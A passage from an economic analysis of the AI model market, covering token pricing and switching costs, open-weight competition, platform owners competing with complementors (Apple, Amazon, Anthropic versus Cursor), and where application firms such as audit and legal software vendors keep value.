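That condition matters because providers of closed models, which don't release the models' parameters, seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks and open-weight models in 10.5 percent. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers got a better model rather than a lower price. A firm that can't move to a newer or smaller model misses most of the price decline.

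Most closed models kept their launch price throughout, so providers rarely raised prices on customers who would have found it hard to leave. This is some evidence that providers won't exploit such customers, but the market was growing very fast, and a price increase would also have put off new customers.

Spending per task can rise even while token prices fall. Suppose a model answers a question with 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs 10 cents. The price then falls to $2 per million, and the firm replaces the single answer with an agent that reads files, checks its work and tries again. If the agent uses 200,000 tokens, the task costs 40 cents.

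Customers also spend part of the saving on better models. On OpenRouter, the average price of a million input tokens stayed near $1 during 2025, while the median score of the models that processed them rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a common index of ability. Larger bills make switching more attractive. If switching costs $400,000 and cuts the bill by 30 percent, a firm that spends $2 million a year on models would recover the cost in eight months, while one that spends $20,000 a year has little reason to switch.

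### How customers respond to prices and new models

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which usage changes when the price rises by 1 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from 32,539 observations in daily OpenRouter data on open-weight models, which several companies may host at different prices.

Comparing all the models on the same day gives a price elasticity of −0.55. This understates how much usage responds to price, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model gives −1.08. The strictest comparison, which also controls for lasting differences between hosts and each model's daily ups and downs, gives −1.11. By that estimate, a host that cuts its price by 10 percent gains about 11 percent more usage.

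That response is surprisingly small, given that the hosts sell the same model. If customers moved freely, the cheapest host should take nearly all the traffic. A profit-maximising host facing an elasticity of 1.11 would charge about ten times its running cost, which is hard to believe when more than 20 companies host some of these models. The daily data probably capture only the quickest reactions. Hosts also differ a lot in speed, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many customers, so part of the response comes from the software's choices.

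Demirer and colleagues conclude that a general price cut would not raise total spending in the short run, since total demand should respond less to price than demand for a single host does. They accept that it may over several years, as firms find new uses. Their estimates don't measure how readily a firm would switch from Claude to Gemini, because closed models cost nearly the same at every host that sells them.

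When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. MIT FutureTech's 2026 workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, reports more generally that new models seldom draw their demand from the users of rival developers.

Yet market shares on OpenRouter changed a lot. Anthropic had about half of all usage in early 2025, Google had just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI then took a large share with a cheap coding model. Shares could shift this much even if existing products mostly stayed with their provider, provided that new products chose different ones. Existing products might stay because switching is difficult or expensive, or because models are good at different things and customers are satisfied with the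 one they have.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young software firms, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent usage. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching, so they probably change models more readily than a bank or hospital would.

### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models cost nearly 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured ability. A firm that uses an open-weight model can also change supplier without changing model. It may have to check the new host's speed and security, but it keeps its prompts, tests and tuning. In December 2025, OpenRouter listed 90 companies that run models for customers, up from 27 in November 2024. Fourteen open-weight models were each available from at least ten of these companies, while most closed models had a single seller.

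Even so, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter usage reached only 45 percent in August 2025, up from about 25 percent in January, and fell back to 25 percent by December. These figures are a year old, and the models have changed since. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and reputation.

The cost of switching models may be another reason. If the loan-contract firm spends $200,000 a year on its model, a 90 percent discount saves it $180,000 a year. It would take more than four years to recover the $800,000 cost of switching, and by then the firm would probably have replaced the model anyway. A new firm has nothing to redo, so it gets the full saving at once.

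Open-weight models can also help firms that never use them. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an economic model in which customers who gain little from AI take the cheap open alternative and those who gain most stay with the premium provider. The provider then cuts its prices for customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their use between the two. Customers do pay very different prices. On OpenRouter, the average price paid per million input tokens was $1.40 for search engine optimisation, against $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The legal figure probably isn't representative of firms like Harvey, whose customers have much more at stake.

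### A provider's choice between openness and control

Providers can influence how hard it is to leave. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this choice with a model that has two periods. In the first there is a single provider. It chooses a fee w₁ and a level of openness η₁, meaning how much of its technology others can inspect and reuse. An application firm then decides how much effort Q₁ to put into adapting the model, which costs it

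cQ₁² / (1 + η₁),

where c is a constant. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the firm does more of it and pays more in fees.

A rival provider arrives in the second period. Whatever the first provider revealed also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. But the application firm has experience with the first model, and a parameter k measures how far each unit of past effort lowers the cost of adapting that model again. In the second period both providers charge a low fee and open fully. The firm therefore stays with the first provider if

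kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

The left side is the advantage from experience, and the right side is what the rival gained from the first provider's openness.

The table works out three cases with the paper's illustrative numbers. The application firm earns 5 per unit of use before fees, c is 1, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can't exceed 1.5. Profits cover both periods.

| Effect of experience (k) | Provider's strategy | First fee | First openness | Provider's profit | Application firm's profit |
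|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 | 35.5 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 9.0 | 40.5 |

When experience matters little, the provider opens its model fully, charges the high fee and lets the application firm leave, because keeping the firm would require closing the model almost completely. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest. Under Defend, the provider opens the model only as far as it can without losing the firm. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the firm builds up a lot of experience, which lets the provider keep the firm even with a fairly open model. The application firm does worst in the middle case, Defend, where it pays the high fee for a model that is hard to adapt.

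In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues drew a policy conclusion from this that they called the "openness trap". A provider that must open fully knows it will lose the customer, so it charges the high fee while it can. The application firm then adapts the model less, and society may be worse off.

The November 2026 version keeps the three strategies, but the trap now arises only under certain conditions. Compulsory openness raises welfare under Defend, changes nothing under Harvest, and does harm under Dominate only if k is high enough. With the numbers above, k must be between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the very top of the range the model allows. The trap can also disappear if part of the firm's experience helps with the rival's model, which seems realistic. The loan-contract firm, for example, could carry over $1.2 million of its $2 million investment.

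Xu and colleagues also softened their result on subsidies. In the 2025 version, they warned that a provider could capture an entire subsidy meant to help firms adopt AI. In the new version, a subsidy that moves the provider from Defend to Harvest benefits both providers, the application firm and its users, before counting the cost to the government. A subsidy that moves it from Dominate to Defend still backfires, because the provider raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

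In practice, application firms use several AI models at once and consider future profit when they decide how much to adapt, but the theoretical model leaves out both. A firm that looked ahead might spend more on test questions and less on work it would lose by leaving its provider. The theoretical model also assumes that all providers' AI models are equally good, which fits poorly with a market where the leading model changes every few months.

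The 2025 version used Meta's Llama as its main example of Dominate. But Meta gave Llama away to most users, so it had no licence fees to recover later. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives a simpler explanation, which is that Meta earned its money from advertising and its first model was too far behind the leaders to sell.

### When the provider changes the product

A model provider controls part of what an application can do, whereas an app store controls whether it reaches its customers. Nzembayie and Urbano call this reliance on the model provider capability dependence. The provider can change the price, limit the number of requests, forbid certain uses or update the model, so a popular application can get worse even though its maker has changed nothing.

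The study covers OpenAI and the firms around it from June 2020 to August 2025, and draws on 100 company announcements, public reactions to 32 events and evidence on 24 ventures. Reactions on two developer forums, scored from −1 to +1, averaged +0.8 in the first phase and −0.3 in the crisis of 2025. By then OpenAI had announced the end of its Assistants API, so firms that had built on it had to rebuild central parts of their products.

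When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models that people relied on. Some users complained that the new model followed instructions less reliably, and others said it wrote worse fiction. OpenAI soon restored access to older models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up".

The study is good evidence that customers resented losing the choice, but weak evidence of how much this harmed application firms. Angry people are more likely to post, and the forums mix developers with people who simply use ChatGPT. OpenAI's quick retreat also suggests that its customers had more power than the study's emphasis on control implies. Nzembayie and Urbano present Harvey as deeply dependent on OpenAI, but Harvey added Claude and Gemini in 2025, so even a closely tied firm could find alternatives once good ones existed.

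A model can also become unavailable against its provider's wishes. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). The models returned on July 1.

Suppose a firm earns $50,000 a day from a product that works only with one of those models. It would lose $950,000 over the 19 days. If a tested replacement costs $200,000 a year to maintain, it is worth the money if the firm expects such an interruption at least once every five years or so. A replacement from another American company gives only partial protection, because the same government can restrict that company too. For example, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An open-weight model on the firm's own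 computers is safer in this respect, if it is good enough for the job.

### Whether the rivalry will last

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among AI laboratories. In September 2023, they had seen OpenAI well ahead with GPT-4. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's in only about 55 percent of comparisons. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

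They still thought the market might become concentrated, mainly because of the cost of training. Spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled each year. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up, there is room for six developers. If that $60 billion doubles while the cost of training triples, there is room for four. In the journal version, Korinek and Vipra (2025) say that such economies of scale could lead to natural monopolies, in which one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. They did not claim to know whether costs or revenue would grow faster.

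Their other main reason is a feedback loop in research. A developer with better AI can use it to build the next model sooner, so its lead may grow with each new model. They thought network effects were much weaker than on older platforms.

The OECD's figures so far don't fit this forecast. Firms kept entering the market until at least April 2026, and the developers with the best offers still changed every few months. A strong feedback loop should have kept the same developer in front. Low prices are less reassuring. Korinek and Vipra note that several older digital markets also went through years of losses and intense competition before one or a few firms took over. Anthropic's large operating loss in 2025 is equally consistent with that pattern and with healthy competition.

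The number of developers also exaggerates the choice a particular firm has. Of the 85 developers in Demirer and colleagues' data, 75 released open-weight models and only 10 sold closed ones, a number that had not grown since April 2025. Demirer and colleagues also measured concentration for each kind of work with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares in percent. A market split equally between two firms scores 5,000, and one split among three scores about 3,300. Programming, health and marketing all scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation came close to 8,000. An application firm may therefore find that its competitors use only two or three of the 47 developers in the market.

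If several leading developers left the market, open-weight models would still limit what the remaining ones could charge. Application firms could keep using the copies they had, but these would become outdated unless someone kept paying to train new models and give them away.

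## When a platform owner competes with the firms that build on it

An application firm can't protect itself by switching models if its model provider starts selling the same product. Anthropic, for example, supplies models to Harvey but has also directly signed up Freshfields, the kind of large law firm Harvey wants as a customer. Strategy researchers call it *platform-owner entry* when a platform owner launches a product that competes with its complementors. The practice is much older than AI, and software developers call it "Sherlocking", after Sherlock, an Apple search program that took over the functions of an independent program called Watson.

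### Why owners enter, and why they hold back

A platform owner's obvious motive for competing with complementors is profit. If Apple takes 30 percent of an app's sales, the developer keeps the other 70 percent, and Apple can compete for that share by offering a similar app. An owner may also want more control over its users, since a popular complementor could demand better terms or take those users to a rival platform. Or the owner may think that poor complements are making the platform less attractive.

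A platform owner seeking profit can be expected to copy the best-selling products, while one trying to improve its platform can be expected to enter where products are poor. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tested this on Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers. In June 2013 they recorded 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. The products it chose had higher prices, more sales and better reviews, which suggests it was seeking profit. Apple seems to choose differently, tending to enter app categories where users are dissatisfied, developers innovate little and a few apps dominate, according to research that Leyden (2026) cites in *Sherlocking*.

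Entry can also discourage investment by complementors that the owner still needs. Suppose a platform has ten product categories, and the owner earns $10 million a year in commission from each. Entering one category would raise its earnings there to $18 million, a gain of $8 million. But if complementors in the other nine then invest less and their sales fall by 10 percent, the owner loses $9 million in commission, which leaves it $1 million worse off than if it had stayed out.

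Companies that built devices around Intel's processors had to make costly investments specific to its technology. In field studies, Annabelle Gawer, Michael Cusumano and Rebecca Henderson found that Intel tried not to compete with these companies, and entered their markets mainly where it was dissatisfied with their products. Amazon's sellers invest much less, but Zhu and Liu found limited evidence that Amazon behaves similarly. Some products sell only if somebody answers customers' questions, and each extra answer a month from sellers lowered the odds of Amazon's entry by about 10 percent. Zhu and Liu couldn't tell whether Amazon wanted sellers to keep making this effort or didn't want to do the work itself. Either way, an investment that ties a complementor to a platform can weaken the complementor's position in a dispute over terms while making the platform owner less likely to compete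 with it.

### Envelopment, self-preferencing and imitation

*Envelopment* happens when a platform owner adds another firm's function to a platform that the firm's users already use. Microsoft included its own browser and media player with Windows, and Netscape and RealNetworks lost their markets. The owner's version doesn't have to be better. If people value an independent media player at $20 and the one already on their computer at $15, the independent company can charge at most $5.

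*Self-preferencing* means the owner treats its own product better than its complementors' products. It can place its product higher in search results, make it the default or exempt it from fees. On a $10 sale, an independent developer who pays Apple's 30 percent fee keeps $7, while Apple keeps the full $10 on its own app. Zhu's survey *Friends or foes?* (2019) mentions the European Union's record fine against Google for favouring its own comparison-shopping service.

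An owner can also imitate products using data that only it has. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024) point out in *Competing with the platform* that an app store's owner can see a developer's prices, updates and customers' purchase histories, most of which an ordinary competitor would have to guess. Amazon's product choices are consistent with such imitation but don't prove it, because Zhu and Liu took their sales ranks and reviews from public web pages, and any retailer could have used these to pick the same products. Zhu and Liu also cite a journalist's interviews with Amazon executives, which suggest that the company did learn from its marketplace.

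### Apple's 22 entries into the App Store

The broadest evidence is Leyden's study of 22 occasions between September 2016 and April 2021 when Apple entered a market in its own App Store. In ten cases, Apple released a separate app, such as Translate or Measure, which people could choose to use. In the other twelve, it built the function into the iPhone's operating system, as with new camera and note-taking features, so everyone who updated their phone received it.

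To decide which apps Apple was competing with, Leyden used a language model to turn each app's description into a list of numbers, and counted an app as a competitor if its list was close enough to the one for Apple's product. He then followed these apps for nine months before and nine months after Apple's entry, and did the same for similar apps on Google Play, where Apple had not entered. Let A₀ and A₁ be an outcome on the App Store before and after, and G₀ and G₁ the same outcome on Google Play. The estimated effect is

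(A₁ − A₀) − (G₁ − G₀).

If the number of new apps fell from 10 a month to 7 on the App Store and from 10 to 9 on Google Play, the estimated effect of Apple's entry would be a loss of two apps a month. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer only if the number of new apps would have changed by the same amount in both stores without Apple's entry.

The table gives the average effects and the share of markets in which Leyden found a statistically clear effect.

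| Outcome | Average effect | Clear effect in the same direction | Clear effect in the opposite direction | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apps | −22% | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| Apps leaving | About +2%, not distinguishable from zero | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Price of existing apps | +$0.42 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Share of existing apps that are free | −5.8 points | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| Share of existing apps updated each month | +1.0 point, not distinguishable from zero | 9% | 5% | 86% |

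Apple's entry deterred newcomers but did not, on average, drive out existing apps. Leyden suggests that these apps stayed because their developers had already paid to build them and could keep them listed at little cost. The average effect on exits is also close to zero partly because exits rose in some markets and fell in others. Within a market, the apps most similar to Apple's product got worse ratings, while slightly less similar apps got better ones.

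Developers' prices rose even though Apple's product was free. Most of the increase came from developers who started charging for apps they had been giving away. The average price rose by $0.59 where Apple built the function into the operating system, but by only $0.05 where it released a separate app.

Leyden's main explanation is that Apple takes the users who care most about price. Suppose an app has 900 casual users and 100 keen ones. The developer can earn $1 a year from each user by showing advertisements, or charge $5, which only the keen users would pay. Advertising brings in $1,000 and charging only $500, so the app is free. If Apple's free version then attracts all the casual users, advertising would bring in just $100. The developer would now do better by charging the keen users $5, provided they think the app is worth $5 more than Apple's, though its income would still be half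 what it was before.

Leyden treats his price results with too little caution. His appendix shows all 399 note-taking apps it covers as free in the nine months before Apple entered that market in September 2017, but only 41 percent as free in the nine months after. The camera and developer-tool markets, which Apple entered in the same month, look much the same. In the five markets Apple entered in September 2016, every app appears as free for the whole 18 months. It is hard to believe that nobody charged for a note-taking app before September 2017. A change in how the data supplier recorded prices would produce the same pattern, and the comparison with Google Play would cancel the error only if paid apps were equally common in both stores. Four of Apple's five entries in late 2017 were built-in features, so such an error could also explain much of the gap between built-in features and separate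 apps.

The finding about new apps is more reliable because it doesn't depend on prices. But it covers only nine months and doesn't show whether the missing apps would have been any good.

### What earlier studies found

Amazon's entry into its sellers' product markets seems to have helped buyers and hurt sellers. Zhu and Liu compared products Amazon had started selling with similar ones it had not. The products Amazon entered had about the same prices as the others, but their shipping was $1.84 cheaper and they sold better. The affected sellers cut the number of products they offered by 24.1 percent relative to other sellers. Amazon had entered fewer than two of each seller's products on average, so the experience apparently discouraged them from offering other products too. However, Amazon chose which products to enter, and Zhu and Liu could match products only on features they could observe,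 so other differences may explain part of these results.

Developers may also react before the owner competes with them. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, found 31 cases in which Apple had competed with iPhone developers. In 84 percent of those cases, Google entered the same market on Android, usually after Apple. An Apple launch therefore warned Android developers that Google might follow, and Wen and Zhu used this to measure the effect of the threat alone. They studied flashlights, podcasts and Guided Access, a function that locks a phone to one app.

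Threatened developers innovated 5.1 percent less on the affected apps and raised their prices by 1.8 percent. They also updated their other apps 4 percent more and released more new ones. Developers of popular apps instead innovated 7.8 percent more on the affected apps, perhaps because they hoped to compete with Google or sell their businesses to it. In an earlier version of the work, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (2016), Wen and Zhu found that developers cut back further once Google actually entered. Many of the apps, such as flashlights, offered much the same features, so some of the lost innovation probably mattered little to users.

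Google's launch of its Photos app in May 2015 had the opposite effect. In *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016) compared photography apps on Android with apps in categories Google had not entered, using developers' release notes to identify major updates. In the published version (2018), which covers 6,620 apps, Google's entry made a major update 9.6 percent more likely. One explanation is that Photos got people interested in photography apps in general, which brought independent developers more users and feedback. Foerderer and colleagues found more support for this than for the possibility that developers were racing to keep up with Google. Larger and more diversified developers responded most.

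Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi studied how developers responded to Apple's Files app, released in September 2017. Developers who had published only on the App Store updated their affected apps 126 percent more often, though from a low base, since the average app in the category got about one update every 13 months. Developers who had also published on Google Play moved effort to that store and didn't update their affected apps any more than before. The study also looked at similar entries by Microsoft and SanDisk and found no meaningful response. This is good evidence that developers react to the owner's power over the platform and not just to the arrival of a large competitor.

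Their result also raises a problem for Leyden's estimate. Suppose both stores would have received 100 new apps, and Apple's entry leads ten developers to publish on Google Play instead. The App Store then gets 90 and Google Play 110, a gap of 20 apps, even though the App Store lost only ten. Leyden gets similar results when he leaves out apps available in both stores, but that comparison would still include an app that its developer moved entirely to Google Play.

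### Why the results differ

The disagreement comes partly from differences in what platform owners sell. Amazon sells the same item as the outside seller, who can then compete only on price and service. Apple's apps resemble those of independent developers but are never identical, so a developer can still serve people who want something more specialised. Leyden's finding that the closest competitors fared worst fits this explanation.

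Timing also matters. Google Photos was a surprise and brought a lot of publicity. The Android developers in Wen and Zhu's study faced a threat from Google without the publicity of a launch, so it makes sense that most of them cut back.

The studies also measure different things, and none measures developers' profits. An extra update may come from a developer who has more customers or from one who is afraid of losing them. If the 126 percent increase after the Files app was defensive, the developers may have worked harder for less money. The effect also seems to depend on who owns the platform. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) found that Apple's entries helped independent developers, while Google's reduced their user numbers.

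Results vary so much that one case is a poor guide to the next. Leyden found no clear change in update frequency in 86 percent of his markets, although the Files app alone would have suggested a burst of updates.

### Cursor and Claude Code

Coding assistants are the best-known case in AI. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, launched in March 2023 and relied heavily on Anthropic's models. Early on, Cursor accounted for 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee cited in Bao Yilong's (鲍奕龙) Chinese history of Cursor, *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* (2026). In February 2025 Anthropic released its own coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. Its executives had reportedly assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. A year later Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more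 than Cursor.

Anthropic also showed that it could withhold its models. In June 2025, while OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to buy Windsurf, another coding start-up, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid supplying a company that its main competitor was about to own, rather than to punish a complementor. But Bao reports that Cursor's managers saw the cutoff as a threat to their own company's survival. Zhu's survey includes an older parallel, in which Twitter cut off the live-video app Meerkat.

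In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff that the company had to build its own model. Like Harvey, it started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi. In April SpaceX, which owns the AI model Grok, got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, or else pay it $10 billion and supply it with computing power. By November, Grok was the only model named in the main menu of Cursor's website, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*. A menu is weak evidence of which models customers run, but Cursor had clearly become much less dependent on Anthropic.

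It is harder to say how much Claude Code hurt Cursor. Cursor grew quickly despite the competition, with annualized revenue passing $1 billion by the end of 2025 and reaching a reported $2.7 billion by about June 2026. But its gross margin was persistently negative, which can happen when a firm competes with its own supplier. Suppose a programmer's monthly use of Claude costs Cursor $30 at Anthropic's list price but costs Anthropic $12 in computing. If each company charges $20 a month for a subscription, Cursor would lose $10 on this customer and Anthropic would make $8.

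But Anthropic would have made $18 by selling the same $30 of Claude to Cursor. Selling directly to the customer for $20 makes sense only if Cursor might otherwise have sent the work to another company's model, or if Anthropic expects to earn more from the customer later. So the easier it is for application firms to change models, the more reason a model provider has to sell directly to those firms' customers.

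Anthropic may not keep what it gained either. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that some companies were leaving Cursor for Claude Code because of higher prices. Others bypassed both and cut their coding bills by up to 97 percent by using open-source harnesses, which are programs that let a model read files and run commands. A firm that builds on a platform can also enter the platform owner's market. *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork* (PYMNTS, 2026), also from July, described Cursor's reported plan for a general-purpose agent that would compete with Anthropic's own.

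### Customer service

A company that makes AI agents for customer service could face competition from the model provider and from the company whose software already holds the orders and messages, such as Shopify for online shops or Salesforce for larger businesses. Salesforce has sold its own service agents, called Agentforce, since 2024, while independent products such as Intercom's Fin also work with Salesforce's help desk. The best measurements come from Shopify, although they cover chat apps in general rather than AI agents.

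*Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (Assabese, Celis and Destefanis, 2026) tracks weekly how many shops had each of 7,708 apps installed between 2019 and 2026. In July 2021 Shopify relaunched its own chat app as Shopify Inbox. Until then, the chat app market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, had fallen from 5,100 to 2,900. It then climbed to a peak of 5,500 as Inbox spread to nearly 400,000 shops.

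Tidio, the leading independent chat app, gained a median of 193 shops a week in the half-year before the relaunch and 48 a week in the half-year after. The relaunch may not have caused this slowdown, because growth slowed more in about a third of all app categories over the same period. When Shopify launched an app for email sign-up forms in November 2022, the leading competitors showed no detectable slowdown.

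Shopify has also left a market, shutting down its Product Reviews app in May 2024. Within a year the app had disappeared from 191,290 shops. Competitors picked up only 17 to 32 percent of these installations, probably because many shops had the free app installed without really using it. If the same is true of Inbox, its share of installations overstates how much business it took from independent chat apps. Two of the study's three authors have an interest in the subject because they work for Judge.me, which makes the leading reviews app. But their result does not obviously help Judge.me, whose growth slowed in the year after Shopify left.

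An AI agent that gives refunds needs access to the shop's orders, and Shopify controls that access. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic could build a good service agent and still have to ask Shopify or Salesforce for the data, so the older platforms are better placed to enter this business.

### How entry in AI differs from entry in an app store

Some features of AI make entry easier for a model provider than it was for Apple. Apple had to develop a translation app to compete with other translation apps, whereas Anthropic's models could already write code, and Claude Code mainly gave them a way to work on a programmer's files. A model provider can also see from its invoices which uses are growing, even if its contracts stop it from reading customers' data. It also sells its competitors their most expensive input. Apple takes a share of an app's revenue, so a free app may pay it nothing,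 but an application firm has to pay for tokens whether or not its own customers pay. The provider can favour its own product by giving it new models first or reserving computing capacity for it when capacity is scarce.

Reaching users is harder for Anthropic than for Apple. When Apple adds a function to the iPhone, roughly three-quarters of recent devices have it within a year. Anthropic has no comparable way to put Claude Code on programmers' computers, so it has to win each customer much as Cursor does. An iPhone developer who falls out with Apple loses the iPhone's users, but Cursor could keep its users and switch to another model. A model provider that competes with a large customer may therefore lose that customer and strengthen a rival, as happened when Cursor turned to SpaceX. Microsoft and Google can reach users more easily than Anthropic because they can add AI functions to office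 software that people already have open all day.

No one seems to have estimated yet how a model provider's entry affects the firms that build on its models. The studies that Leyden reviews cover app stores, retail, newspapers and television, not AI models. Cursor's revenue doesn't show the effect of Claude Code, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. A comparison like Leyden's would need similar products that the entry didn't affect. Coding has none, because OpenAI and Google released coding agents within months of Anthropic's, and most independent coding tools run on several companies' models. Legal work might offer a better comparison if one provider entered it well before the others, but Harvey uses models from three providers.

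## What application firms can own that model providers cannot easily replace

Harvey and its rivals can all buy Claude, and Anthropic can sell the same model directly to law firms. To charge more than the model costs, Harvey has to add something that neither its rivals nor Anthropic can easily copy.

### What firms add to a rented model

*Complementor Value Co-Creation in Generative AI Platform Ecosystems* (Heimburg, Schreieck and Wiesche, 2025) studies how firms that build on OpenAI's models make them useful to customers. Its embedded case study treats OpenAI's ecosystem as one case and examines the complementors within it. Some of these firms' products worked inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI controlled what the user saw, while firms whose products called a model through the API controlled their own interface.

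Developers of both kinds of product face two problems. A model accepts almost any request and can return almost any answer, which Heimburg and colleagues call open-endedness. It is also inscrutable, because nobody can say exactly how it turns a given input into an output. A model may answer the same question differently twice, whereas a mapping service returns routes in the same format every time. The study found four ways developers deal with these problems. The four might work as follows in a tool that answers tenants' questions about their leases.

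- *System instructions* tell the model to cite a clause for every answer.
- *Context data* give it the tenant's own lease.
- *Input curation* turns "can they throw me out?" into a question about the clause on termination.
- *Output revision* rejects an answer that cites a clause the lease doesn't contain.

Heimburg and colleagues identify two strategies behind these methods, the reap logic and the differentiation logic. *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (Tchuente Mondjo, 2026) describes reaping as using the AI "as is", but Wessel et al., who edited the journal issue containing Heimburg and colleagues' study, describe it as structuring the interaction so that the model becomes reliable enough to use. A firm that differentiates adds exclusive data or specialised processing that neither its competitors nor a customer using ChatGPT can reproduce.

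According to Wessel et al., a reaping firm does useful work, but less of that work is needed as models improve. Suppose a model alone answers 80 of 100 lease questions correctly, and the firm's instructions and checks raise this to 95, a gain of 15. If the next model alone answers 93 correctly and the firm raises that to 97, the firm adds only four correct answers, even though its product has improved. Wessel et al. explain how firms create value with OpenAI's models, but not how much of that value the firms keep as profit.

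### Which parts of a product can move to an agent

*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) starts from the premise that customers buy specialist AI products to avoid the cost of connecting separate tools and handling errors. Suppose a finished accounting product costs $100,000 a year. Separate tools would cost $60,000, plus $70,000 to connect them and handle errors, so the customer buys the finished product. If an AI agent cuts that $70,000 to $10,000, the separate tools become cheaper, at $70,000 in total.

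Some founders and investors therefore advise specialist firms to "go headless", which means giving up their own screens and workflow and selling their expertise as functions that general agents can call. This may bring them many more users. But suppose the accounting product also kept the records that the customer needs to defend its decisions, and replacing them would cost $50,000 a year. The separate tools would then cost $120,000, and the customer would stay with the finished product.

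Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish the *interface boundary*, where users ask for work and software directs it, from the *accountability boundary*, which covers evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility. An agent can often take over the interface while responsibility stays where it was. In *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), they turn this distinction into a test based on how much it costs to establish that an output is correct and defensible, and whether a contract, warranty or insurance policy can shift responsibility for it to another firm. The answers lead to three positions.

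- A *component* is right when checking is cheap and responsibility can move. The firm sells a function for agents to call and competes on accuracy, speed and price.
- An *integrated* product is right when checking is expensive or responsibility can't move. Agents may start work or ask about its progress, but the evidence and approvals stay in a system that the accountable party controls.
- A *dual-track* firm sells some functions as components and keeps the rest integrated.

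They call evidence trails, review procedures, sign-off rights and official records *accountability assets*. These are often co-specialised in Teece's sense. For example, an audit assistant works better with a history of past reviews, and it makes new reviews faster.

### An audit product, task by task

Suppose a firm sells auditing software to accounting firms. Hydari and Muzaffar regard audit evidence and sign-off as a clear case for integration, though they would let outside services do limited tasks. The table applies their two questions to five parts of the product.

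| Task | How to check the result | Who can answer for mistakes | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract figures from invoices | Compare a sample with the originals | The software supplier, under a warranty | Component |
| Match invoices to payments and flag anomalies | Check the flagged items, and search again for missed ones | The supplier for accuracy, the accounting firm for relying on it | Component, if the audit system keeps the record |
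| Draft the audit notes | An auditor compares them with the evidence | The accounting firm | Component for the draft only |
| Decide whether an error is large enough to matter | A second experienced auditor reconsiders it | The accounting firm | Integrated |
| Sign the audit opinion | Review the whole file | The accounting firm and the auditor who signs | Integrated |

Sampling lets an auditor check the extraction quickly. If she compares the data extracted from 300 randomly chosen invoices with the originals and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the invoices have errors in their extracted data. At a minute each, that takes five hours, whether there are 10,000 invoices or a million. But if the client estimates that its customers will fail to pay $2 million of what they owe, there is no original to compare the estimate with, and a second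 auditor may need nearly as long as the first to judge whether it is reasonable.

By this reasoning, the software firm should take a dual-track approach, for example by selling invoice extraction to any agent while keeping the evidence and approvals in its own system.

The test is harder to apply than the table suggests. Hydari and Muzaffar class legal research as a component because a lawyer can easily check the cases it returns. But the lawyer may have to repeat the search to learn whether the tool missed an important case. The classification also depends on how an analyst defines the task, since invoice extraction is a component by itself but part of the evidence once an audit relies on it. Hydari and Muzaffar rightly call their cases illustrations rather than empirical tests.

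### Rule debt

Customers that hand work to agents may later face a problem that Hydari and Muzaffar call *rule debt*. It builds up when a company's rules move out of managed systems and into prompts and agent instructions that nobody tracks. The name is based on technical debt, Ward Cunningham's term for the future rework that quick software fixes create.

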